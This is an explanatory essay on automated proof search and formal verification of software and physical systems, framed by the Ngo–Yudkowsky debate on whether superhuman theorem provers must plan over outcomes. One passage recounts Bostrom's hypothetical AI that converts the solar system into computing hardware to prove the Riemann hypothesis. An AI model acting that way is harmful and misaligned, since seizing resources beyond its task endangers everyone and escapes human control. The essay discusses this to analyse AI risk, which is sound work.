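# Proof search over formal models of physical systems and software

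## Theorem proving, planning and the question between them

In proof search, a computer looks through possible chains of inference for one that proves a given statement. The statement may be about pure mathematics, such as a claim about prime numbers. It may also be about a pump, an aircraft or a piece of software, if someone has first written a mathematical description of it, called a formal model. A proof about the model of a pump applies to the pump itself to the extent that the pump behaves as the model describes.

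Theorem proving also figures in arguments about the risks of advanced AI. Some researchers hold that any very capable thinker must plan, meaning that it chooses actions by predicting their effects on the world, and that this would make it hard to control. People who doubt this often point to theorem provers, which can be extremely good at a difficult task while apparently having no preference about what happens in the world. They usually have in mind provers that work on pure mathematics. Provers that work on models of pumps and aircraft are a less clear example, because their proofs concern physical systems.

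### Formal proofs and how programs find them

A formal proof is a finite list of statements in an artificial language with an exact grammar. Each statement is an axiom, an assumption of the theorem, or a consequence of earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules. The last statement is the theorem. For example, if the list contains "if the valve is shut, the level does not rise" and "the valve is shut", the rule modus ponens allows "the level does not rise" as the next line. A person or a program can check this step by comparing the form of the sentences, without using their meaning. A formal proof contains every such step, even the many that proofs in journals leave to the reader.

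A proof checker is a small trusted program that accepts or rejects a finished formal proof. In Lean, the programming language behind most recent AI proofs, the checker is a short piece of code called the kernel. Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify that software would work as intended, and mathematicians began using it later, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Lean itself has had bugs, so programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, since a mistake in one is unlikely to turn up in another.

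These checkers got their largest job on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language, by the estimate in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Nobody can read it through. A day later the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of formal mathematics, certified the proof as correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

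- Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is the right one.
- Alpöge's code compiles.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

Programs can do nearly all the work on the last three items. The first requires people who know number theory, because a checker can verify that a proof establishes a statement but can't verify that the statement means what people intended. This was a small job for the Riemann hypothesis, since the definition is short and experts had already vetted it, but a statement about a pump has to include a description of the pump.

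Finding a proof is far harder than checking one. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the whole Riemann proof in about 28 minutes and another in about 3. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks to find it. Finding a proof is harder because the possible steps multiply. If every point in a proof allows *b* next steps, and the shortest proof takes *n* steps, a blind search may have to try up to *bⁿ* chains. With ten options at each of thirty steps, that is 10³⁰ chains. A useful prover therefore needs a way to guess which steps are promising.

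Language models now supply the guesses. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes proof steps in Lean, and the compiler checks each step and returns error messages to the model (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*). In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Horváth and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of search on unsolved problems. Their best agent settled 9 of 353 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. The failed attempts wasted money but did little other harm, because the compiler rejects a bad proof however persuasive it looks.

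That was in May 2026, and AI provers have since become much stronger. Understanding AI recounts that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. The Riemann hypothesis was solved in November. In December, Anthropic published a Claude model's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem on ℓ²* (2026), Go Check Yourself reran the Lean proof, and three separate kernels accepted it.

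### Planning over outcomes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be lethal, has a deliberately abstract description of the kind of thinking that worries him. It is a search for inputs that one feeds into a result function, whose output then goes into a scoring function. In symbols, the search is for an *x* that makes

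S(R(*x*))

high, where R gives the result of *x* and S gives the score of that result. For a driver choosing a route, *x* is the route, R predicts the arrival time and S favours early arrivals. Since the world is uncertain, R will usually give probabilities, and the planner then looks for an *x* with a high expected score, the sum of P(*o* | *x*) · S(*o*) over the possible outcomes *o*.

Planning over outcomes is the case in which R predicts effects on the world. Yudkowsky also calls it "consequentialism", meaning the structure of the search rather than a moral theory.

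Yudkowsky argues that very capable thinking needs this structure, starting from the observation that a person can get food in quite different environments. Something inside the person must in effect be searching for movements that end in food. The alternative, a book of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that", would have to be unmanageably long, because in a complicated world even a simple goal calls for complicated behaviour. A planner with a model of the world can work out the right behaviour when each case comes up. Yudkowsky grants that people contain only fragments of such a planner, but he thinks those fragments succeed to the extent that they approximate the whole.

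The rule-book argument gives good reason to expect that any system that can handle situations nobody listed beforehand uses search, but much less reason to expect that R must be about the physical world.

Proof search fits the formula: *x* is a candidate proof, R is the proof checker, and S is 1 if the checker accepts the proof and 0 if it rejects it. The search can be arbitrarily deep and clever, but R contains no facts about any place or time, and a valid proof gets the same score whatever happens to the people who read it. If a search of this kind can reach superhuman results, then great ability in at least one hard field seems not to require planning over outcomes.

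But the counterexample covers only one way of searching, and a system can be good at mathematics without searching that way. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI agent that, when asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, converts the solar system into computing hardware. The theorem is the same, but in this search *x* ranges over actions in the solar system, R predicts what those actions lead to, and S rewards futures in which a proof turns up. An observer who knows only that a system's task is to prove theorems cannot tell which of the two searches it is running.

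### Ngo and Yudkowsky on theorem provers

Yudkowsky set out this picture of planning in September 2021, in a written debate with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, about how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. Ngo distinguished "solving intellectual problems" from "achieving outcomes in the world", and suggested that a system trained mainly on prediction might understand the world better than people do while being much less of an agent. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever its makers call the task.

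Ngo then considered an AI trained to prove theorems, perhaps by having one part of the system set problems for another part to solve. He expected that it could become far better at this than any human without acquiring goals about the world. He counted GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as some evidence for this, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks but was not very agentic.

Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was probably underestimating how much the two abilities have in common. He argued that people prove theorems with faculties their ancestors used to chip handaxes and deal with one another, and that anyone who doesn't know what the shared machinery is will think the abilities are more separate than they are. Similarly, a system that has learned to drive red cars very well is extremely close to being able to drive blue ones, even if it has never driven a blue car and never needs to.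 Ngo replied that ignorance can also bias people in the other direction, because they may lump human abilities together when they don't know how each one works. Yudkowsky agreed, giving the example of someone who knows nothing about eyes and ears and is too quick to assume that anything that can see can also hear.

Yudkowsky conceded a good deal about theorem proving itself. He thought a shallow mind might find a proof just out of human reach if it had memorised an enormous number of proof patterns through self-play and searched very deeply, without grasping mathematics as abstractly as people do. Ngo said he had in mind something that understands mathematics *more* deeply than people. Yudkowsky later partly conceded this too. He noted that human mathematics is full of goals, since people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, and that an artificial mathematician would need an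 outer framework to direct its search, like that of the game-playing program AlphaZero. But he thought such a framework might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself. He therefore found it plausible that a superhuman prover of formal theorems that is not an agent would be much easier to build, though he added that it might turn out otherwise.

So the two agreed more about provers than about most things, but they disagreed about the implications. Yudkowsky believed that the first people to build very powerful AI would have to use it for some drastic act that stops everyone else from building a destructive one, and he knew of no theorem whose proof would do that. He said that if there were one, he would redirect his research to it at once. He thought natural science was much more dangerous than mathematics, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and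 then design experiments, which means searching for setups with particular causal consequences.

He placed between the two an AI that only analyses data it had no part in producing. He conceded that this problem lacks an important structural property, as does pure mathematics "not describing Earthly objects", but he did not say in that remark what the property is. The most natural reading is that pure mathematics has no world for R to be about, and so no reason to consider how actions change that world.

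The provers of 2026 are an imperfect test of this question, because Ngo was imagining a system that learns from theorems. Claude and Gemini are general-purpose language models that people also use to write software and carry out tasks on computers, so their success in mathematics is little evidence of whether purely mathematical training would produce a planner. Yudkowsky took the Riemann proof as a warning sign. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes his view that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", which includes making AI better at making AI. Understanding AI also considers the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence may not reach far beyond mathematics and coding, and that a model able to solve the hardest problems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

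Proof checking also works outside pure mathematics. Once a machine has a formal model, a claim about how the machine will behave can have a proof that a checker can test.

### When the mathematics describes earthly objects

Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes is a clear case of pure mathematics, because neither its statement nor its proof refers to any object in the world. For any whole number *n*, multiplying all the numbers from 1 to *n* and adding 1 gives a number whose prime factors are all larger than *n*, since dividing it by any number from 2 to *n* leaves a remainder of 1.

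Suppose a water tank holds 100 litres and a controller reads the level once a minute. If the level is at or below 90 litres, the controller leaves the inlet open for the next minute. Otherwise it shuts the inlet. The pipe delivers at most 8 litres a minute, and the tank starts with no more than 90 litres. The theorem is that the tank never overflows. Water enters only during a minute that began with the level at or below 90 litres, so the level can never pass 98.

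A proof checker handles the two theorems in the same way. Lean is used for both kinds of work: Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops the language, lists in its July 2026 news a Microsoft Research report on verifying production code in SymCrypt, a cryptographic library. The theorems differ in what people can do with them. Someone may install the controller because of the theorem about the tank. Relying on that theorem carries a risk that relying on Euclid's does not, because if the pipe delivers 12 litres a minute, the room will flood even though every step of the proof is valid.

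There is no sharp line between the two kinds. The Navier–Stokes equations describe real fluids, but the famous problem about them is mathematical. In 2021, Ngo similarly described modelling the real world as a matter of degree, ranging from physics equations that are barely separable from mathematics to people running around in physical bodies.

A small change to the tank problem brings it closer to what worries Yudkowsky. Suppose the threshold is an unknown, *h*, and the prover must show that some positive *h* keeps the tank from overflowing. By the same reasoning as before, any positive *h* with *h* + 8 ≤ 100 will do, so the prover may return 92. It has searched over possible settings, used a model to work out what each would do to the water, and kept one that met the requirement. In the formula, *x* is the threshold, R is the model of the tank, and S is 1 if the tank never overflows. The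 prover has no pump to operate and need not have any preference about the water, but it has produced a design, selected for its predicted effects on something that somebody could build.

Ngo and Yudkowsky later touched on a related case, planners for hypothetical situations. Their agreement about pure mathematics does not settle whether a search like the one for *h* is still just theorem proving or is already planning over outcomes, with a model in place of the world. The answer depends partly on what the prover can choose. In the simplest case, an engineer has already fixed the whole design, and the prover chooses only the steps of the proof.

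## Proving that a finished design is correct

In engineering, verification means proving that a finished design meets its specification, a precise statement of what the design must and must not do. It starts with a formal model of the machine and its surroundings.

### A tank and two controllers

A tank holds *x* litres of water. (In the formula for planning, *x* stood for a candidate in a search. Here it is a water level.) Each minute a pump adds *u* litres, which is either 0 or 2, and users draw *d* litres, which may be 0, 1 or 2. The level a minute later is

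*x*′ = *x* + *u* − *d*.

The specification is that *x* always stays between 1 and 9.

These few lines are a formal model. Its state is what one must know about the system now to work out what can happen next, which here is just the level. Its transitions are the possible steps from one state to another, given by the equation. The environment is everything the engineer does not control, in this case the users, who may draw any permitted amount in any order. The model also contains assumptions, which are conditions on the environment under which the guarantee holds. They include that nobody draws more than 2 litres a minute and, less obviously, that whatever runs the pump receives the true level without delay.

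A program has a formal model of the same kind. Its state is the contents of its memory and its current position in the instructions. A transition is the execution of one instruction, and the environment is whatever input arrives from users, files and networks.

Now take two controllers for the pump. Controller A pumps for the next minute when the level is 4 or less, and controller B pumps when it is 7 or less. An engineer could run either of them for a month without trouble and still not know whether some unlucky pattern of draws would empty the tank. A proof can settle this with an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Suppose the tank starts somewhere between 1 and 9 litres, and try the property "*x* is between 1 and 9". While the pump runs, the level cannot fall, because users take at most the 2 litres that the pump adds, and it can rise by at most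 2. While the pump is off, the level cannot rise, and it can fall by at most 2. That leaves two cases for each controller:

| Controller | Level now | Pump | Level a minute later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 4 | on | 1 to 6 |
| A | 5 to 9 | off | 3 to 9 |
| B | 1 to 7 | on | 1 to 9 |
| B | 8 or 9 | off | 6 to 9 |

Every entry in the last column lies between 1 and 9, so if the level is within the limits now, it will be within them a minute later. The same reasoning applies to every minute after that, so both controllers are safe for as long as the tank runs.

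A computer could have reached the same result without an invariant by trying all nine levels with all three draws, which is 27 cases per controller. But ten tanks have 9¹⁰ joint states, about 3.5 billion. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) describes this exponential growth as the main limit on methods that explore states exhaustively. Software with unbounded data has infinitely many states, so a computer cannot check them one by one. An invariant covers all of them with one argument, so most of the difficulty in verifying a large system lies in finding invariants.

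### What the prover can choose

Written out in full, the theorem about A is this: for every starting level between 1 and 9, and for every endless sequence of draws *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃, … in which each draw is 0, 1 or 2, the level under controller A is between 1 and 9 at every minute. In symbols, with *e* for a behaviour of the environment, it has the form

∀*e* Spec(A, *e*),

which reads "for every environment behaviour, this design meets the specification".

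The "for every" ranges over what the users might do, while controller A is a constant in the statement. A prover can still choose between proofs. If the tank starts at 5 litres, for example, "*x* is between 3 and 6" is also an invariant for A, and using it gives a different proof from the one above. A more powerful prover may find a proof sooner or find a shorter one, but the choice of proof doesn't change the controller, whose threshold remains 4. If the prover could also choose the threshold, it would be doing synthesis, the search for a design that provably meets a specification.

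This search uses a model of the tank but does not select anything about the tank itself. It either returns a proof or runs out of time, and people then decide what to do.

### When the readings arrive late

Suppose the sensor is slow, and each reading shows the level of a minute ago. Nobody draws any water, the tank starts at 5 litres, and the first reading is also 5. Under controller B the following happens:

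| Minute | True level | Reading | Pump for the next minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | on |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | on |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | on |
| 3 | 11 | 9 | off |
| 4 | 11 | 11 | off |

The tank exceeds its limit of 9 because its readings are delayed. The proof about B contains no mistake, but it applies only to a tank with immediate readings.

Controller A copes with the same delay, but the old proof doesn't show that, and someone has to build a new model to find out. The level alone is no longer enough to work out what happens next, so the state must now include the reading as well. The obvious candidate for an invariant, "the level is between 1 and 8", fails. If the reading is 4 and the true level is 8, A pumps, and the level goes to 10 when nobody draws. That combination can never in fact arise, because a level of 4 a minute ago can have become at most 6. The prover needs an invariant strong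 enough to exclude it:

- The level is between 1 and 8.
- If the reading is 4 or less, the level is at most 6.
- If the reading is 5 or more, the level is at least 3.

Every step preserves this version. When the reading is 4 or less, the pump runs, and a level of at most 6 rises to at most 8. When the reading is 5 or more, the pump is off, and a level of at least 3 falls to no lower than 1. The last two conditions also carry over to the next minute, because the current level becomes the next reading and no level can change by more than 2 in a minute. So A stays between 1 and 8 for every pattern of draws if the tank starts in a state that meets all three conditions. People and programs typically find invariants for larger systems in the same way, by strengthening a property until every step preserves it.

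The original theorems gave A and B exactly the same guarantee, but the two differed in how close they let the water level get to the tank's limits. With prompt readings, A settles between 3 and 6 litres and B between 6 and 9. A can also fail if readings arrive two minutes late and users draw 2 litres every minute, because the tank can drop from 5 litres to 3 to 1 and then run dry.

### A kernel and a compiler

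Proofs of this kind exist for software that people use. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the computer. According to the seL4 project's own history, the team completed the main proof on July 29, 2009, when it removed the last "sorry", a marker that stands in for a missing proof.

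*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a small kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. The team wrote an abstract specification of what every call to the kernel should do, then proved that the C program never departs from it. Their method, called refinement, treats the specification and the program as state machines. The proof shows that each step the program can take has a matching step in the specification, after which the two states still correspond. The team did this in two stages, using a more detailed specification between the abstract one and the program.

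The environment in this theorem is much less restricted than the users of the tank. Klein and colleagues modelled ordinary programs as able to change any memory they can access in any way, so the proof covers harmless, buggy and malicious programs alike. Among other things, the proof implies that the kernel never crashes, enters an infinite loop or follows a null pointer, as long as the assumptions hold.

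The proof required more than 150 invariants. Some are mundane, such as the rule that no two objects in memory overlap. Others relate distant parts of the system. For example, if a permission to reply to a task exists, that task must be waiting for a reply. This second kind takes a lot of work to prove because the team has to show that no operation anywhere in the kernel breaks the invariant. In the first stage of the proof, invariants took about 80% of the effort.

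The seL4 proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, nine for tools and libraries that others could reuse and 11 for seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. When the team added a new way for tasks to reply to each other, re-verification took about a person-year. Donaldson points out that three critics of formal verification, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, had predicted this kind of problem in 1979, arguing that real programs keep changing and that there was no reason to expect a modified program to be easier to verify than the original. Donaldson thinks the language models of late 2025 considerably reduced the effort verification takes, because they are so good at writing formal proofs.

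The proof effort also changed the kernel. The first stage led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the more detailed one. About half of them fixed bugs, such as missing checks on user input, and the rest made the proof easier. Ordinary use had turned up 16 defects in the C code, and verifying it uncovered another 144. In practice, verification is a loop in which a proof attempt fails, somebody edits the design, and the attempt starts again. In this project people made the edits, and the prover, Isabelle, worked on one fixed version of the kernel at a time.

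Klein and colleagues explicitly assumed that the C compiler, the assembler code, the hardware, cache management and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. They also conceded a cynic's point that their proof shows only that the program has the same bugs as the specification. But they answered that the specification is easier to reason about, because it is a third of the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, and that whole classes of bugs are gone.

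The compiler was a natural next concern, because it translates the source code that people verify into the machine code that runs, and a mistake in it can invalidate the guarantee. Xavier Leroy, a French computer scientist, built a compiler called CompCert together with a proof that it translates correctly. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* restates the theorem, which has the "for every" form: for every source program *s*, every compiled program *c* and every behaviour *b* that doesn't involve an undefined operation, if the compiler turns *s* into *c*, and *s* has behaviour *b*, then *c* has behaviour *b*. A behaviour is the program's whole record of input and output, plus whether it ever stops.

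The CompCert compiler took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq. The compiler's code accounts for 14% of the lines, definitions of the languages for 10%, and the proof for the remaining 76%. Leroy kept the line count down partly by checking the output of one step instead of proving its code correct. That step assigns a program's variables to the processor's few registers, using a rule of thumb that is hard to verify. A small checker, which is proved correct, tests each assignment, and compilation stops if the test fails.

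Leroy listed what a user of CompCert still had to trust: the mathematical definitions of C and of the processor's language, the unverified parts at either end of the compiler, the tools that turned his Coq code into a running program, and Coq itself. The definitions worried him most, because a proof that compilation preserves a program's meaning is only as reliable as the definition of that meaning.

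### Testing the compilers

Four researchers at the University of Utah soon gave CompCert a hard test. They had written Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, each with exactly one correct result. They compiled every program with several compilers, ran the outputs and compared the results. If one compiler's program printed a different number from the others, that compiler was probably wrong. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes 325 bugs that the team reported to the makers of 11 compilers over three years. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

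CompCert also had bugs at first. It got a comparison between −1 and a small number wrong, for example. This bug and five like it were in the unproved front end, the part that reads C source code. Two more bugs came from the definition of the processor's language, which left out the 16-bit limit on one field of a PowerPC instruction. CompCert produced instructions with numbers too large for that field, and the assembler, the next program in the chain, caught them. The tank with slow readings failed in much the same way. In both cases, the model left out a hardware limit, and the proof was valid for hardware without that limit.

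Leroy's team extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues found no mistranslations in the development version of early 2011 after about six years of processor time. They saw none of the optimisation bugs that they had found in every other compiler. This is a very good comparison between verified and unverified code that does the same job, but Csmith's programs contained no strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, so the test didn't reach those parts of the language. John Regehr, who worked on Csmith and later went back to testing CompCert, noted that confidence in the compiler also depends on correct formalisations of C and the x86 processor. CompCert now handles almost all of the 2011 standard for C, on four families of processors.

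### The HACMS trials

The HACMS (high-assurance cyber-military systems) programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software against people trying to do damage, rather than with random test programs. Its test vehicles included a small quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the trials.

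A "red team" of professional hackers first attacked the unmodified vehicles. They had six weeks and full access to source code and documents, and they found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

The researchers then rebuilt most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, largely in a new language that rules out common memory errors. They proved that the new system is free of such errors and drops every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. They also proved that every proper message that reaches the quadcopter eventually has its effect on the motors. This proof has to assume that the message arrives, because that depends on the environment, and jamming the radio can prevent it. The red team spent another six weeks trying to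 break in, again with all the source code, and failed.

For a harder trial, the researchers next put seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer to divide it into two sealed partitions. One held the verified code, and the other ran Linux and an ordinary camera application, because some of the software in real vehicles will always be unverified. They did much the same on the helicopter. Then they gave the red team full administrator rights inside the Linux partition, to simulate an attack that had already partly succeeded. In six weeks, the red team could not get out of the partition or disrupt the flight. In one test, they attacked from inside the partition while the quadcopter was in the air. They broke the camera application, but everything the aircraft needed for flight kept working.

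These results deserve considerable weight because the same kind of team had broken into every vehicle at the start. But we can't tell from the trials how much of the improvement came from the proofs, because the researchers also replaced an old, insecure program with new code written by specialists in a safer language, which alone should have helped. The partition test is the strongest evidence that the proofs helped, since the attackers already controlled a large body of ordinary code and only seL4's separation kept them from the rest of the system. The trials' rules excluded hardware attacks and physical access, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

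Researchers later tried the methods on other vehicles. According to Fisher in *Formal Methods at Scale*, Congress then told the Pentagon, in a clause of a defence act, to study the tools from HACMS and similar programmes.

### Where bugs turn up in verified systems

If proofs fail mainly at their assumptions, then bugs in verified software should occur mostly where the proved part meets everything else. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) checked this in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* by examining three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each stores copies of data on several servers and has to keep the copies consistent when servers crash and messages get lost, which is notoriously hard to program.

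Researchers examined three verified research prototypes for more than eight months and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the thin unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. They found none in the protocols, the intricate rules for keeping copies of the data consistent, whereas mature unverified systems have many bugs there. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the proofs covered the protocols, where one would otherwise expect the worst bugs.

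Some of the broken assumptions are as simple as the late reading:

- Verdi's developers assumed that one call to the operating system returns a client's entire request. Sometimes it returns only part, and the server crashed.
- Chapar's developers used an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicated message could overwrite new data with old.
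- A piece of Verdi's code that came directly from the verified part crashed when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because it ran out of memory for nested function calls. The model had no limit on that memory.

The code that crashed in the last bug did have a proof, but the proof left out a fact about computers. Whether code has been proved is therefore not quite the right way to tell where bugs can occur.

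One of the specification bugs was a disputed omission. IronFleet's servers recognise repeated requests and carry out each one only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, and the damaged program still passed verification because the specification didn't require the feature. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew this and didn't think their guarantee should include it. Both sides agreed on what the program did, but not on what a user would take "correct" to cover.

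The bugs in the tools were potentially worse, because two of them could make the verifier accept incorrect programs. More recently, Lean had a similar bug. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean accepting a very short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the bug affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

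A recent test of code verified in Lean had a result similar to Csmith's. AI agents had rewritten zlib, a widely used data compression library, in Lean and proved the new version correct. The main theorem, according to Lean (2026), is that compressing any data and then decompressing the result returns the original, provided that the limit on output size is large enough. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the blogger kirancodes had a Claude agent attack the code, after removing the theorems and documentation so that they wouldn't reveal it was verified. In about 19 hours, the agent ran the program more than 105 million times on malformed inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code.

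It did find two bugs elsewhere. No theorems covered the part of the program that opens archive files, and a 156-byte file that listed a false, enormous size for its contents made the program run out of memory. A second file, which listed an even larger size, exposed a fault in Lean's runtime, the code that every Lean program needs to run. When reserving memory, the runtime added 24 to the requested size. If that size was close to the largest number a 64-bit computer can represent, the sum wrapped round to a very small number, and the runtime reserved about 23 bytes for something vastly larger. Every proof about a running Lean program depends on the runtime being correct, so this fault affected far more than one compression library.

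All of these assume that the hardware works correctly, and that assumption can fail too. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) describes the verification of a processor with extra features that stop programs from accessing memory they aren't allowed to use. The verification revealed around 30 bugs in the design, nearly all in those protective features, and some were exploitable. Software running on that chip could have been insecure even if the proof about the software was correct.

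Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests that target the verified code's surroundings rather than the code itself, for instance by duplicating network messages and interrupting writes to disk. These tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found. More verification also helps. Fisher and colleagues report that the seL4 team later proved that the compiled kernel behaves as its C source does, so the team no longer has to trust the compiler. But each such proof still depends on assumptions at a lower level, and the lowest level always includes some claim about a physical object that nobody can prove.

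### Checking the model while the system runs

The remaining approach is to keep checking the assumptions after the system is in use, which engineers call run-time monitoring. Nora Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency that funds verification with AI. She expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people will have to trust only the specifications and assumptions. The plans she describes in *Safeguarded AI* therefore include a program that compares incoming observations with the mathematical model of the environment and reports anything that doesn't fit.

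For the tank, such a monitor could calculate how much water users must have drawn each minute by adding the amount pumped to the last reading and subtracting the new one. The model allows only 0, 1 or 2. Any other result shows that the model is wrong somewhere, and the monitor would raise an alarm.

Suppose this monitor runs on controller B with the late readings, which were 5, 5, 7, 9 and 11. In the first minute the pump added 2 litres and the reading stayed at 5, so the monitor calculates that users drew 2 litres. Nobody drew anything, but the model permits a draw of 2. For each of the next two minutes the monitor calculates a draw of 0. It first gets an impossible result, −2, at minute 4, when the reading rises from 9 to 11 with the pump off. By then the tank has been over its limit for a minute. The assumption was false from the start, but the readings were consistent with it for the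 first three minutes.

A second instrument, such as a meter on the outlet pipe, would have helped. If the meter shows no flow, the monitor calculates that the level reading at minute 1 should be 7, receives 5, and raises the alarm while the true level is still 7. What a monitor can catch depends on which quantities people choose to measure, and they choose them with some idea of what might go wrong.

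Other monitors watch for the harm itself, rather than for a mistake in the model, and override the controller when the harm is close. On the tank, this could be a float switch that cuts the pump's power whenever the water is above 7 litres. With the switch, B's late readings would let the level rise only to 9 litres. In the last phase of HACMS, the researchers gave the quadcopter and the helicopter a monitor of this type, a geofence that takes over if a bug or an attack is about to send the aircraft out of a permitted area. For the helicopter, they proved the geofence software correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. Fisher and colleagues report that malicious software could not get the helicopter out of its zone, whether a dishonest maintenance worker loaded it or it came preinstalled on a camera.

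A small monitor is much easier to verify than a whole autopilot, and its guarantee doesn't depend on why the rest of the system misbehaved. But the guarantee does depend on correct sensor readings. A float can stick, and a geofence is no use if the aircraft's position estimate is wrong. The system also needs a safe fallback. Suppose an operator shuts down the pump when the alarm goes off at 7 litres. Assuming that users draw at most 2 litres a minute in total, the level can drop to 5, 3 and 1 over the next three minutes, so the operator has that long to find the fault before the tank may run dry.

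## Getting a plan out of a proof that one exists

The theorems about the tank each contained a fixed controller, so the prover only had to choose the steps of its proof. A theorem can also claim that something exists. "Some threshold keeps the tank from overflowing" doesn't specify a threshold, and the most direct way to prove it is to find one and show that it works. Logicians call an object that makes an existence claim true a witness. If the claim is that some course of action leads to a goal, the witness is a plan.

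QA3, a program from the late 1960s, answered questions by proving theorems, and it returned the witness along with the "yes". Cordell Green used it to solve puzzles, write short programs and plan for a robot that his colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute were building (*Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, 1969).

### Pushing an object from b to c to d

In Green's simplest example, a robot can push an object from place *b* to place *c*, and from *c* to *d*. Every statement about the object includes the state of the world in which it holds, so at(*b*, *s*₁) means that the object is at *b* in state *s*₁. An action is a function that takes one state and gives another: push(*b*, *c*, *s*) is the state that results from pushing the object from *b* to *c* in state *s*. (Green's formulas also name the object, which is unnecessary here because there is only one.) The model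 consists of three axioms:

- A1: at(*b*, *s*₁).
- A2: for every state *s*, if at(*b*, *s*), then at(*c*, push(*b*, *c*, *s*)).
- A3: for every state *s*, if at(*c*, *s*), then at(*d*, push(*c*, *d*, *s*)).

To ask how the object can get to *d*, Green gave QA3 the theorem

∃*s* at(*d*, *s*),

which reads "there is a state in which the object is at *d*". The theorem contains no actions. But QA3 can refer to a later state only by applying push to an earlier one, so the name of the state is also a description of how to reach it.

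QA3 worked by contradiction. It assumed the object is never at *d* and combined this with the axioms until something impossible followed. Its one main rule, resolution, takes "P or Q" and "not P or R" and concludes "Q or R". Often the two versions of P match only for certain values of their variables, so the program substitutes those values throughout. Green used these substitutions to build the plan. He attached an "answer literal", ANSWER(*s*), to the negated theorem. It does not affect the reasoning, but whatever the proof substitutes for *s* also appears inside it.

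| Line | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not at(*d*, *s*), or ANSWER(*s*) | negated theorem |
| 2 | not at(*c*, *s*), or at(*d*, push(*c*, *d*, *s*)) | A3 |
| 3 | not at(*c*, *s*), or ANSWER(push(*c*, *d*, *s*)) | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | not at(*b*, *s*), or at(*c*, push(*b*, *c*, *s*)) | A2 |
| 5 | not at(*b*, *s*), or ANSWER(push(*c*, *d*, push(*b*, *c*, *s*))) | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | at(*b*, *s*₁) | A1 |
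| 7 | ANSWER(push(*c*, *d*, push(*b*, *c*, *s*₁))) | lines 5 and 6 |

Line 7 contains only the answer, so the proof is complete. Read from the innermost brackets outwards, the answer is a plan for the robot to push the object from *b* to *c* and then from *c* to *d*.

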